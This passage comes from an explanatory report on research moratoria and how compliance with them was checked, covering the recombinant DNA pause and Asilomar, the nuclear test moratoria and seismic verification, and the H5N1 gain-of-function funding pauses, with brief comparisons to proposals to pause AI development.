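| New antibiotic resistance in bacteria | Defer, unless the strain or nature already has it | Allowed; moderate or high containment for established human pathogens |
| Toxin genes in bacteria | Defer, unless the strain already has them | Defer |
| DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses | Defer | Allowed with moderate containment; weakened bacteria and plasmids for all but purified, harmless segments |
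| Random DNA fragments from mammals and birds | Weigh carefully | Allowed with moderate containment and weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Not listed separately | Defer |
| Cultures above 10 liters that could make harmful products | Not listed separately | Defer |

The pause was not really over for researchers who wanted to copy random fragments of mammalian DNA, because they had to wait for the weakened bacteria and plasmids still under development. This was stricter than the 1974 request, in which the signers had asked such researchers only to think carefully.

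An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar rules the day after the conference as interim conditions for federally funded work. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, though the National Academies found that industry followed them voluntarily. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money, so it could enforce the rules that had replaced the voluntary moratorium.

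### Did everyone comply?

The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed" but offers no evidence. Cook-Deegan more carefully states that no violations of the voluntary phase are known, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission considering human cloning in 1997.

Some people certainly stopped. Curtiss put his pledge in writing within about a month and sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside his polio studies that used the technique. The plasmid requests suggest that others would have started Type 2 experiments if nobody had objected. The moratorium therefore probably did restrain research, although it lasted only seven months and still allowed plenty of interesting work.

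It is much harder to establish whether everyone stopped. The signers asked for no reports or inspections, and the NIH committee first met after the moratorium had ended. It is also unclear how many laboratories could have broken the moratorium. The letter mentions only "several groups" planning to extend the technique to new sources of DNA. The Asilomar guest list, with about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, gives only a rough idea of the field's size, because Berg chose the guests and they included lawyers, officials and virologists who did no gene splicing.

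A laboratory's own staff, its close rivals and the colleagues who supplied its materials were best placed to notice a breach. Berg and Cohen could see who was asking for plasmids, but a laboratory could grow its own supply from one sample, and the Stanford and San Francisco groups had already shared their plasmids. Publication offered another check, because biologists gain little from a discovery they keep secret. But a researcher could have done an experiment in November 1974 and published it the following year as new work.

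Biologists did not always keep such promises. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, worried about hybrids of SV40 and a virus that infects human airways. NIH agreed to send these and similar cultures only to outside researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding. Fredrickson mentions in a note that a number of them did not comply with it. Those researchers had each signed an agreement, while most of the people covered by the 1974 request had signed nothing.

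Compliance was probably high, since the field's leading researchers had made the request themselves and the wait was short. But the later record shows that a breach could easily stay hidden.

### Breaches of the NIH guidelines

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. The UCSF team wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which the NIH committee had provisionally approved in January but the NIH director had not yet certified. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher, heard of the approval through two telephone calls and began work without understanding the difference between approval and certification. On February 4 the team learned that the plasmid was not certified. They continued working on the existing clones until at least March 3, by which time Ullrich had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene.

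William Rutter, who headed the department, telephoned NIH's deputy director about the matter and later testified that the call was meant to convey the fact "but not to create a need to disclose." Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19 and repeated the cloning with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and, as it turned out, less safe. The university announced its success in May without mentioning the breach, which became public in September when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. A Senate hearing followed, but NIH and the university took no further action.

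In December 1995 a federal judge in a patent lawsuit found that the team had kept DNA from the forbidden experiment and published data from it as if they came from the permitted one. The evidence included Ullrich's notebook and letters that Rutter and another laboratory head, Howard Goodman, had sent each other by registered mail. Goodman's notes on a March 1977 call to Genentech, the biotechnology company Boyer had co-founded, read in part: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." NIH and the university had missed all this in their original investigations. The judge declared the insulin patent unenforceable, and the university appealed.

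Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly thought the dangers imaginary, had broken no rule but at first fared worse than the UCSF researchers, who had broken the guidelines and lost a few weeks. An environmental group learned through a freedom-of-information request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. His recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months while investigators established that the agreement was missing because of a bureaucratic tangle.

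Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules. In July 1980 he treated two patients with the inherited blood disease thalassemia, one in Israel and one in Italy, by giving them cells exposed to recombinant DNA. He had told the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. His university's review board rejected the treatment the day after he finished. Rumors spread among blood researchers, and Cline denied the experiments to an NIH bioethicist. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as department chair and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH money or for related research. Cook-Deegan considers his violation of the rules protecting patients much more serious than his breach of the DNA guidelines.

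Rumors and reporters exposed the two real breaches, and outside activists found the missing paperwork at Harvard. Routine inspection uncovered none of these cases. NIH also had a reason not to look too hard for violations in 1977, because its director was trying to persuade Congress that flexible rules were enough. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the UCSF breach that spring might have led to stricter legislation.

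### Who decided what the question was

Mertz had worried about eugenics as well as tumors, but the organizers of Asilomar kept the discussion to laboratory safety. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told them that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision that they were not competent to make.

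Even on safety, the scientists lacked some of the expertise they needed. Anderson asked the plasmid panel's members which of them had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) collects decades of such criticism and argues that Asilomar let the people developing a technology define its risks, then left the public to react. It also reports Berg's reply that the conference succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. He had a point, because the participants only just agreed on containment in three and a half days, and a debate about eugenics or biological weapons would almost certainly have prevented any statement. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats the NIH guidelines as a success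 that depended on scientists' involvement, and praises the participants' openness to other disciplines, the press and the public.

But the narrow agenda only postponed the wider argument. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, though none became law. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the work while a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The city then wrote essentially the NIH guidelines into local law. This weakens the case for keeping the public out, since ordinary residents proved able to handle the technical questions. It also suggests that wider participation might not have changed the safety rules much. The board's work did not settle whether anyone should engineer genes at all.

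The guidelines were easier to relax than many had feared. By early 1978, Berg could cite more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of that year and again in 1980.

### Judgments at fifty, and the comparison with AI

For the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted. Watson, however, had called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown" in 1977. Both men were judging their own decision, and nobody can observe how Congress or the public would have reacted without the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces commercial ambitions to the same frog-DNA experiment that had heightened fears about safety, which complicates the account of the scientists' caution as disinterested.

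Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who organized an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, sees a parallel between the uncertainty then and the uncertainty about AI now. He wants people to remember how well-trained scientists disagreed about a powerful technology and changed their minds. His comparison is about how to deliberate, and does not depend on AI companies being as willing to stop as biologists were.

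Blue and Hogan reject Asilomar as a model for AI. They criticize a 2017 conference at the same site, where the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, produced 23 voluntary principles. They argue that it repeated the original's worst feature by letting developers and their allies set the terms of debate. They also point out that the biologists stopped first and used the time to write rules, whereas the institute published its principles years before its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training.

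Berg doubted that the model would work for other disputes. Looking back after 25 years, in a passage reproduced in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, he wrote that the biologists had settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form. He thought newer disputes were too often tied up with economic self-interest and conflicts over values. The insulin case supports his point about economic self-interest, since within two years of Asilomar money had begun to influence how biologists handled the rules. AI companies were already competing for customers when the 2023 letter appeared, and most of them did not depend on a public funder that could cut off their money.

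## Nuclear test moratoria and the means of checking them

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 mostly trusted one another, and nobody inspected their laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they suspended nuclear tests in 1958, but outsiders can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away because it shakes the ground and can scatter radioactive debris. They cannot detect an AI training run this way. Small explosions are much harder to detect, and governments still argue about them.

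### The moratorium of 1958–61

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, but the United States and Britain continued theirs. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts, to study whether anyone could police a ban. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, the experts thought that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

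On August 22, the day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain made a parallel declaration. The halt would begin on October 31, when treaty negotiations opened, and all three countries held more tests before then. Time reported that the Western commitment depended on the Soviets setting off no explosion that Western monitors could detect. Under that condition, a Soviet test too small to detect would not have released the West from its promise.

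The Soviet government had not accepted the starting date. It claimed the right to keep testing until it had matched the number of Western tests since March, and it exploded two devices on November 1 and 3 without announcing them. The US Atomic Energy Commission disclosed the explosions on November 7. Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer bound but would hold off testing "for the time being." Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), found no public evidence of another Soviet test until the fall of 1961, although instruments picked up some suspicious signals.

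The three governments never agreed on a common text, and their promises soon diverged. Britain promised not to test for as long as the talks continued. On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce its intention first. Five days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeated that his country would not test unless the West did.

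France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded a device of 60 to 70 kilotons on February 13, 1960, and had tested three more by April 1961. Soviet negotiators in Geneva did not mention the French tests until the end of September 1960, although Khrushchev could have argued at once that "the West" had resumed testing, since France was an American ally.

The talks stalled mainly over inspections. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data made small earthquakes much harder to tell from underground explosions than the experts had thought, so inspectors would need to visit more sites. The Soviets correctly challenged the figures. US Air Force analysts had badly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and the error took years to come to light because their work was highly classified. By mid-1961 the United States was asking for 12 to 20 inspections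 a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev insisted that more than three would amount to espionage.

### Preparing during the pause

In June 1961 Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. At the end of August, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume anyway, citing the French tests and the tension over Berlin. The first explosion was on September 1, and by the middle of the month American monitors had detected about ten more. Time magazine put the whole series at about 50 tests. One of them, on October 30, released about 58 megatons, nearly four thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962.

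Experts cited by Jacobson and Stein estimated that such a test series took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer. Soviet preparations must therefore have been under way by March 1961, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating, and may have begun after a summit collapsed in May 1960. Khrushchev may not yet have decided to test when he reassured Kennedy, because a government can prepare before it decides. The preparations did not break the moratorium, which covered only explosions.

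The moratorium gave the Soviet Union a head start. Kennedy had ordered no large-scale preparations for testing because he thought the news would leak and the United States would be blamed as much as if it had tested. The United States resumed underground tests on September 15, 1961, but the early ones were minor, and it did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet government could keep its preparations secret much more easily, so the moratorium put the more open country at a disadvantage.

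American officials had some warning. Their negotiator in Geneva, Arthur Dean, suspected that the Soviets were preparing to test, and Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists and generals were pressing to test a 100-megaton bomb. That summer Dean and McCloy offered to let Soviet or neutral experts inspect American test sites for preparations in return for similar visits to Soviet sites. The Soviets called the idea "impractical." Their refusal was weak evidence of preparations at the time, because the Soviet government objected to almost all foreign inspectors. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

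### Very small explosions at Los Alamos

Meanwhile, the United States was conducting secret experiments of its own. In June 1959, two weapon designers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory reported that several weapons might not be "one-point safe," meaning that if the conventional explosive inside accidentally went off at a single point, it could cause a nuclear explosion. The usual remedy was to redesign the weapon and test it, but the moratorium ruled out testing.

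*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), Los Alamos's own account, describes the experiments the laboratory did instead. Its scientists detonated explosives around much less uranium or plutonium than a bomb needs, then repeated the experiment with slightly more each time until they detected the beginnings of a chain reaction. They did 35 of these experiments from January 1960 onward, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

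Whether the United States was complying depends on what counts as a test. Eisenhower approved the experiments after the Atomic Energy Commission assured him that none would release more energy than one pound of explosive. On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower said publicly that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue, but an outsider would hardly have guessed that this included using explosives to produce fission. Two days later, Los Alamos received word that the experiments were "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Officials kept an announcement ready in case they needed it, but the public learned of the program only from the 1976 memoir of Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky.

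Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of nuclear testing, then defended the experiments by saying they had no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt concede that some had a tiny yield. They propose to call something a nuclear explosion only if it releases at least about as much fission energy per gram as high explosive does. The United States kept its word by that definition, but not if the moratorium banned any nuclear yield. The moratorium's terms didn't settle whether such experiments were allowed, and the government conducting them decided that in secret.

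The experiments brought little military gain. According to Thorn and Westervelt, such experiments contribute almost nothing to the design of new weapons. They did expose dangerous faults, and in one case the laboratory could switch to a safer design because it had tested that design before the moratorium. The experiments also helped preserve some skills, but within a year of the halt, many of Los Alamos's testing experts had moved to other work. This suggests that a pause can weaken a laboratory even when its managers intend to resume testing.

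### Invited seismologists at Semipalatinsk

In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally suspended his country's nuclear tests, while the United States went on testing in Nevada. The following May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismometers near both countries' test sites. The Soviet side approved the proposal within a week. A Soviet scientist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) said the aim was to convince skeptics that monitoring devices inside the Soviet Union could verify a ban.

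Cochran (1987), the physicist who negotiated the agreement, described the project in a prize lecture, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station opened on July 9, 1986. By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometers from the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. NRDC promised in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that better instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons. Technicians were still installing those instruments when the Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987. The visitors therefore monitored less than half of the nineteen-month moratorium, with simpler equipment than planned.

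Once testing resumed, the Soviet government made the Americans switch off their stations around each test. An official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and returned the day after. Getting the seismologists back to the stations took so long that the equipment was down about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm, because the project was meant to detect unannounced tests and each request to switch off gave advance notice of a test. That reasoning holds only while the host asks for shutdowns openly and rarely. During a moratorium, reassurance would depend on a continuous record, so an unexplained gap would be cause for concern.

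On the return visits, the US government limited the Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country and would not let them see the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a method for measuring its yield. The Reagan administration wanted Moscow to accept that method because it suspected the Soviets of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty. Cochran, who was not a neutral witness, accused the administration of fearing research that might show a ban could be verified.

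The project's data helped weaken the charge that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves fade less in the rock deep under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a Soviet test looks larger from abroad than an American test of the same size. Earlier US estimates had not properly corrected for this difference, and preliminary results from the new stations were consistent with Soviet compliance. NRDC also credited the project with swaying Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, but negotiators dropped the measure before it could become law.

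### How to tell a test from an earthquake

Seismologists first locate an event by comparing when its waves arrived at different stations. Location and depth alone rule out many events as possible nuclear tests. In 1960 Soviet negotiators proposed that inspectors ignore any event more than 60 kilometers down, far deeper than anyone can place a bomb, and any event under the deep ocean that produced no underwater sound.

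Next, seismologists examine the shape of the waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground toward some stations and pulls it away from others. Shear waves, which shake the ground sideways, also tend to be stronger relative to the first-arriving compression waves in an earthquake than in an explosion. These differences are clear in large events, but background noise can hide them in small ones.

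A third step is to compare the seismic recording with those of known events nearby. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes in the region than those of China's past tests.

Seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear, since a mining company can set off hundreds of tons of chemical explosive. To confirm that an explosion was nuclear, monitors look for radionuclides, the radioactive atoms that fission leaves behind. A test in the atmosphere scatters them widely. Most stay trapped after an underground test, but xenon gas barely reacts with rock and may seep out through cracks. Some of its radioactive forms decay within hours or days, so finding them means that fission took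 place recently. Analysts then use weather records to trace the air back to a possible source and check for reactors and medical-isotope plants, which also release xenon. A well-sealed test may leak nothing, so finding no radioactive xenon does not rule out a test.

Satellite photographs can show new tunnels, drilling rigs and cables before a test, and sometimes a crater where the ground collapsed afterward. They are the best of the three methods at revealing preparation, but they can't show its purpose. B1 TV's *China bănuită de un test nuclear secret*, a Romanian news report, mentions new tunnels and storage areas at Lop Nor, which China might use for nuclear explosions or for experiments with no nuclear yield.

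The detection threshold is the smallest explosion that monitors can reliably notice. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors would detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with "high probability." The threshold varies from place to place, and a tester can raise it by decoupling, or exploding the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. Nearby stations lower the threshold. According to a 1986 estimate cited by Cochran, 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could monitor a one-kiloton limit even if testers used decoupling. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes a software method that lowers the threshold by matching the waveforms of different events.

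### Accusations since 2025

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, the year governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted in September 2026 that the treaty was still not in force. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the three had signed the treaty. The three largest nuclear powers have not tested for about three decades, if their official records are complete.

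In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and some people thought he was referring to missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and already does so in many ways without explosions. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told senators that the government had not decided on a testing program. According to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions.

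DiNanno justified the order by accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which he said put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage." Both governments deny the accusation. His most specific charge, quoted in Fox News' *US nuclear testing debate reignites after State Dept alleges China nuclear test*, is that China conducted a "yield-producing" test on June 22, 2020, and used decoupling to hide its testing. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Such yields are about a million times that of the largest Los Alamos experiment of 1960–61, but still below one kiloton.

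Another US official, Christopher Yeaw, later described the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he traced to Lop Nor and argued resembled neither an earthquake nor a mining blast. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network replied that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. "With this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause," its head, Robert Floyd, said in a statement reported in National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. China's embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded" and a pretext for American tests.

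The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The ground moved roughly a hundred times less than in the 2022 earthquake, which leaves seismologists far less to compare. The United States may hold secret intelligence that supports the charge, but American intelligence agencies were divided, according to a New York Times report summarized in Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*. Terry Wallace, a former director of Los Alamos, was surprised that DiNanno spoke without qualification in such an uncertain field. Floyd's reply doesn't clear China either, because a successfully muffled test could produce the same signal.

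The American moratorium may have lasted partly because the United States gives up little by observing it. Government laboratories use supercomputer models and other tools to certify each year that the weapons still work. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. China also has reasons to be seen keeping its promise. *Holding the line* (July 2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, celebrated the thirtieth anniversary of China's moratorium as a sign of restraint and reliability.

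On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that American officials accuse China of conducting (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Such measurements may help seismologists judge future signals, but they are unlikely to settle what happened at Lop Nor in 2020 without recordings from close to the site.

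## The influenza papers and the pause on transmissibility research

Monitoring stations can't detect experiments on viruses, so outsiders usually learn of them from talks, papers or grant records. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the US government had funded both groups.

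Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

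### The request to leave out the methods

The editors of both journals asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review the papers. The board had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It mainly feared deliberate misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and judged that the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed. People with a legitimate need for the details were still supposed to get them.

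*Physical Review* held back the uranium papers in 1940, although *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the influenza request unprecedented in the annals of science. Withholding was easier for the physicists because Breit's committee could mail sensitive manuscripts to a small circle of researchers. The people who might need details of the flu mutations worked in laboratories and health agencies around the world, and somebody would have had to decide who qualified. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

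Opposition to the request was also growing. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to consider revised papers with more information on how easily the viruses spread. In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. Its members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed, although Berns's account suggests that the lack of a workable way to redact the papers also influenced the decision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later.

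Both journals complied for as long as the board's request stood, and neither printed the methods before the board dropped the request in March. Publication was delayed by some months, and then anyone could read what the board had wanted to keep from most people. The journals never had to choose between the government's wishes and full publication, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would have withheld the papers for years.

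Even successful redaction would have left the altered viruses in the laboratories, where an accident could release them. Later US rules moved the decision from publication to funding. In February 2013 HHS adopted a framework that required officials above the funding agency to review proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and the agency could not fund a proposal they rejected. One condition for approval was that scientists expected to share the results broadly, so an experiment whose methods had to stay secret would not qualify for funding.

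### The researchers' own moratorium

In January 2012, while the journals were still holding the papers, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in their own work. They still defended the experiments as safe and important, but acknowledged the "intense public debate" and said they wanted time to find solutions.

The pause covered any research that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The signers also promised not to experiment with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. The pause did not restrict most flu research. Within these limits, a laboratory could still study H5N1 strains from nature or work on a vaccine.

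The signers kept extending the pause. After almost eight more months, three leading bird-flu researchers called for work to resume, arguing that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others." In January 2013, a year after the first announcement, the original 39 signers and one more declared the moratorium over. They cited, among other reasons, a December workshop at which NIH had presented a draft of the new funding framework.

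The final framework did not appear until February 21, so researchers who needed American funding for such experiments still had no settled rules when the moratorium ended. Both Fouchier and Kawaoka had relied on that funding. Some of the year's delay might have happened without a pledge, because officials would probably have been reluctant to fund more of these experiments while they were still writing the rules.

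Epstein's history mentions no breach of the moratorium. The signers had made a public promise, so breaking it would have been embarrassing. They also included the two groups that had just shown they could do the work, so a rival was fairly likely to notice a violation. But like the biologists of 1974, the signers set up no inspections, and researchers who had not signed had made no such promise. The signers probably complied, but outsiders had to take this largely on trust.

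### The funding pause of 2014–17

The next pause followed a series of accidents in US government laboratories. In 2014 officials disclosed that staff had shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples and had contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with H5N1. They also found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. These incidents showed that even the country's best-equipped laboratories made serious mistakes, though none involved making viruses more dangerous.

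The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its results were too unpredictable for anyone to weigh the risks and benefits accurately.

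On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for research reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause covered work that already had federal money, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned. It applied to every federal agency, so researchers turned away by one could not get the money from another. An agency head could grant an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security." Epstein stresses "urgently" because necessary work that could wait for the new rules did not qualify.

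The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. The National Academies held two symposia, and a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. Two of the firm's analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later argued in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the field needed more basic research on preventing laboratory accidents. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but each department then had to write its own review procedure. HHS did so in December and lifted the pause for its own research. No other department followed, so the pause formally remained in force for the others.

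The new HHS reviewers received two projects in 2018 that had been frozen in 2014, and approved both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. The halt and its end are documented for these projects in a way that would not be possible for experiments forgone in 2012.

### What a funder can see

In 2012 a flu researcher could stop work without leaving any evidence of it. In 2014 the government knew which projects it was funding, could tell their leaders to stop, and could cut off the money if they refused. The researchers also had a reason to document their compliance. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping et al., 2015), by a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes flu strains that grow well enough for efficient vaccine production. It states that the team completed all the experiments before the government announced the pause.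 Readers could not check that statement themselves, but a false one would have put the team's funding at risk.

The funder also decided what the pause covered. NIH concluded that it did not apply to a grant supporting work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers combined parts of different viruses. Instead, NIH required the researchers to stop and report if a combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified one. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, critics argued that the pause should have covered this work. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19. Epstein thinks the agency was within its rights, given how much judgment the definition required. But as with the small explosions at Los Alamos, an outsider who knew only the public terms could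 not have predicted the ruling.

A funder may also miss work that nobody reports to it. Between 2017 and 2024, HHS evaluated only four proposals under the new procedure, including the two that the pause had frozen. It funded only the less risky part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category that required review. Either many of them misunderstood the category or most such research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

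The system did not cover privately funded research. Executive agencies can attach conditions to their own grants, but they need authority from Congress to control what a company or foundation pays for. Privately funded scientists also want to publish, so journals can catch some of this research, but only after the experiment is over.

### The 2025 order and its unfinished replacement

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research," broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. A stricter review policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect the next day. Two days after the order, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept new proposals for such research, and told grant holders to check their existing projects for it. In a June notice, quoted on a University of Maine research-compliance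 page, NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else at least until a new policy was in place. The notice also covered unfunded collaborations.

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and all 40 were still on hold, according to an article republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu in September 2026.

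The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and re-creating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Research that might fall into one of the seven categories needs clearance from a single government-wide review body.

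The policy provides far more ways to catch violations than the earlier pauses did. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the rules, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. After a false answer, a researcher or institution can lose current federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Institutions with federal life-science money must also report relevant work funded by others, so the government learns of some privately funded research, though it still cannot forbid it. Journals' participation remains voluntary, as it was in 2011. The policy suggests only that editors "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts describing such experiments.

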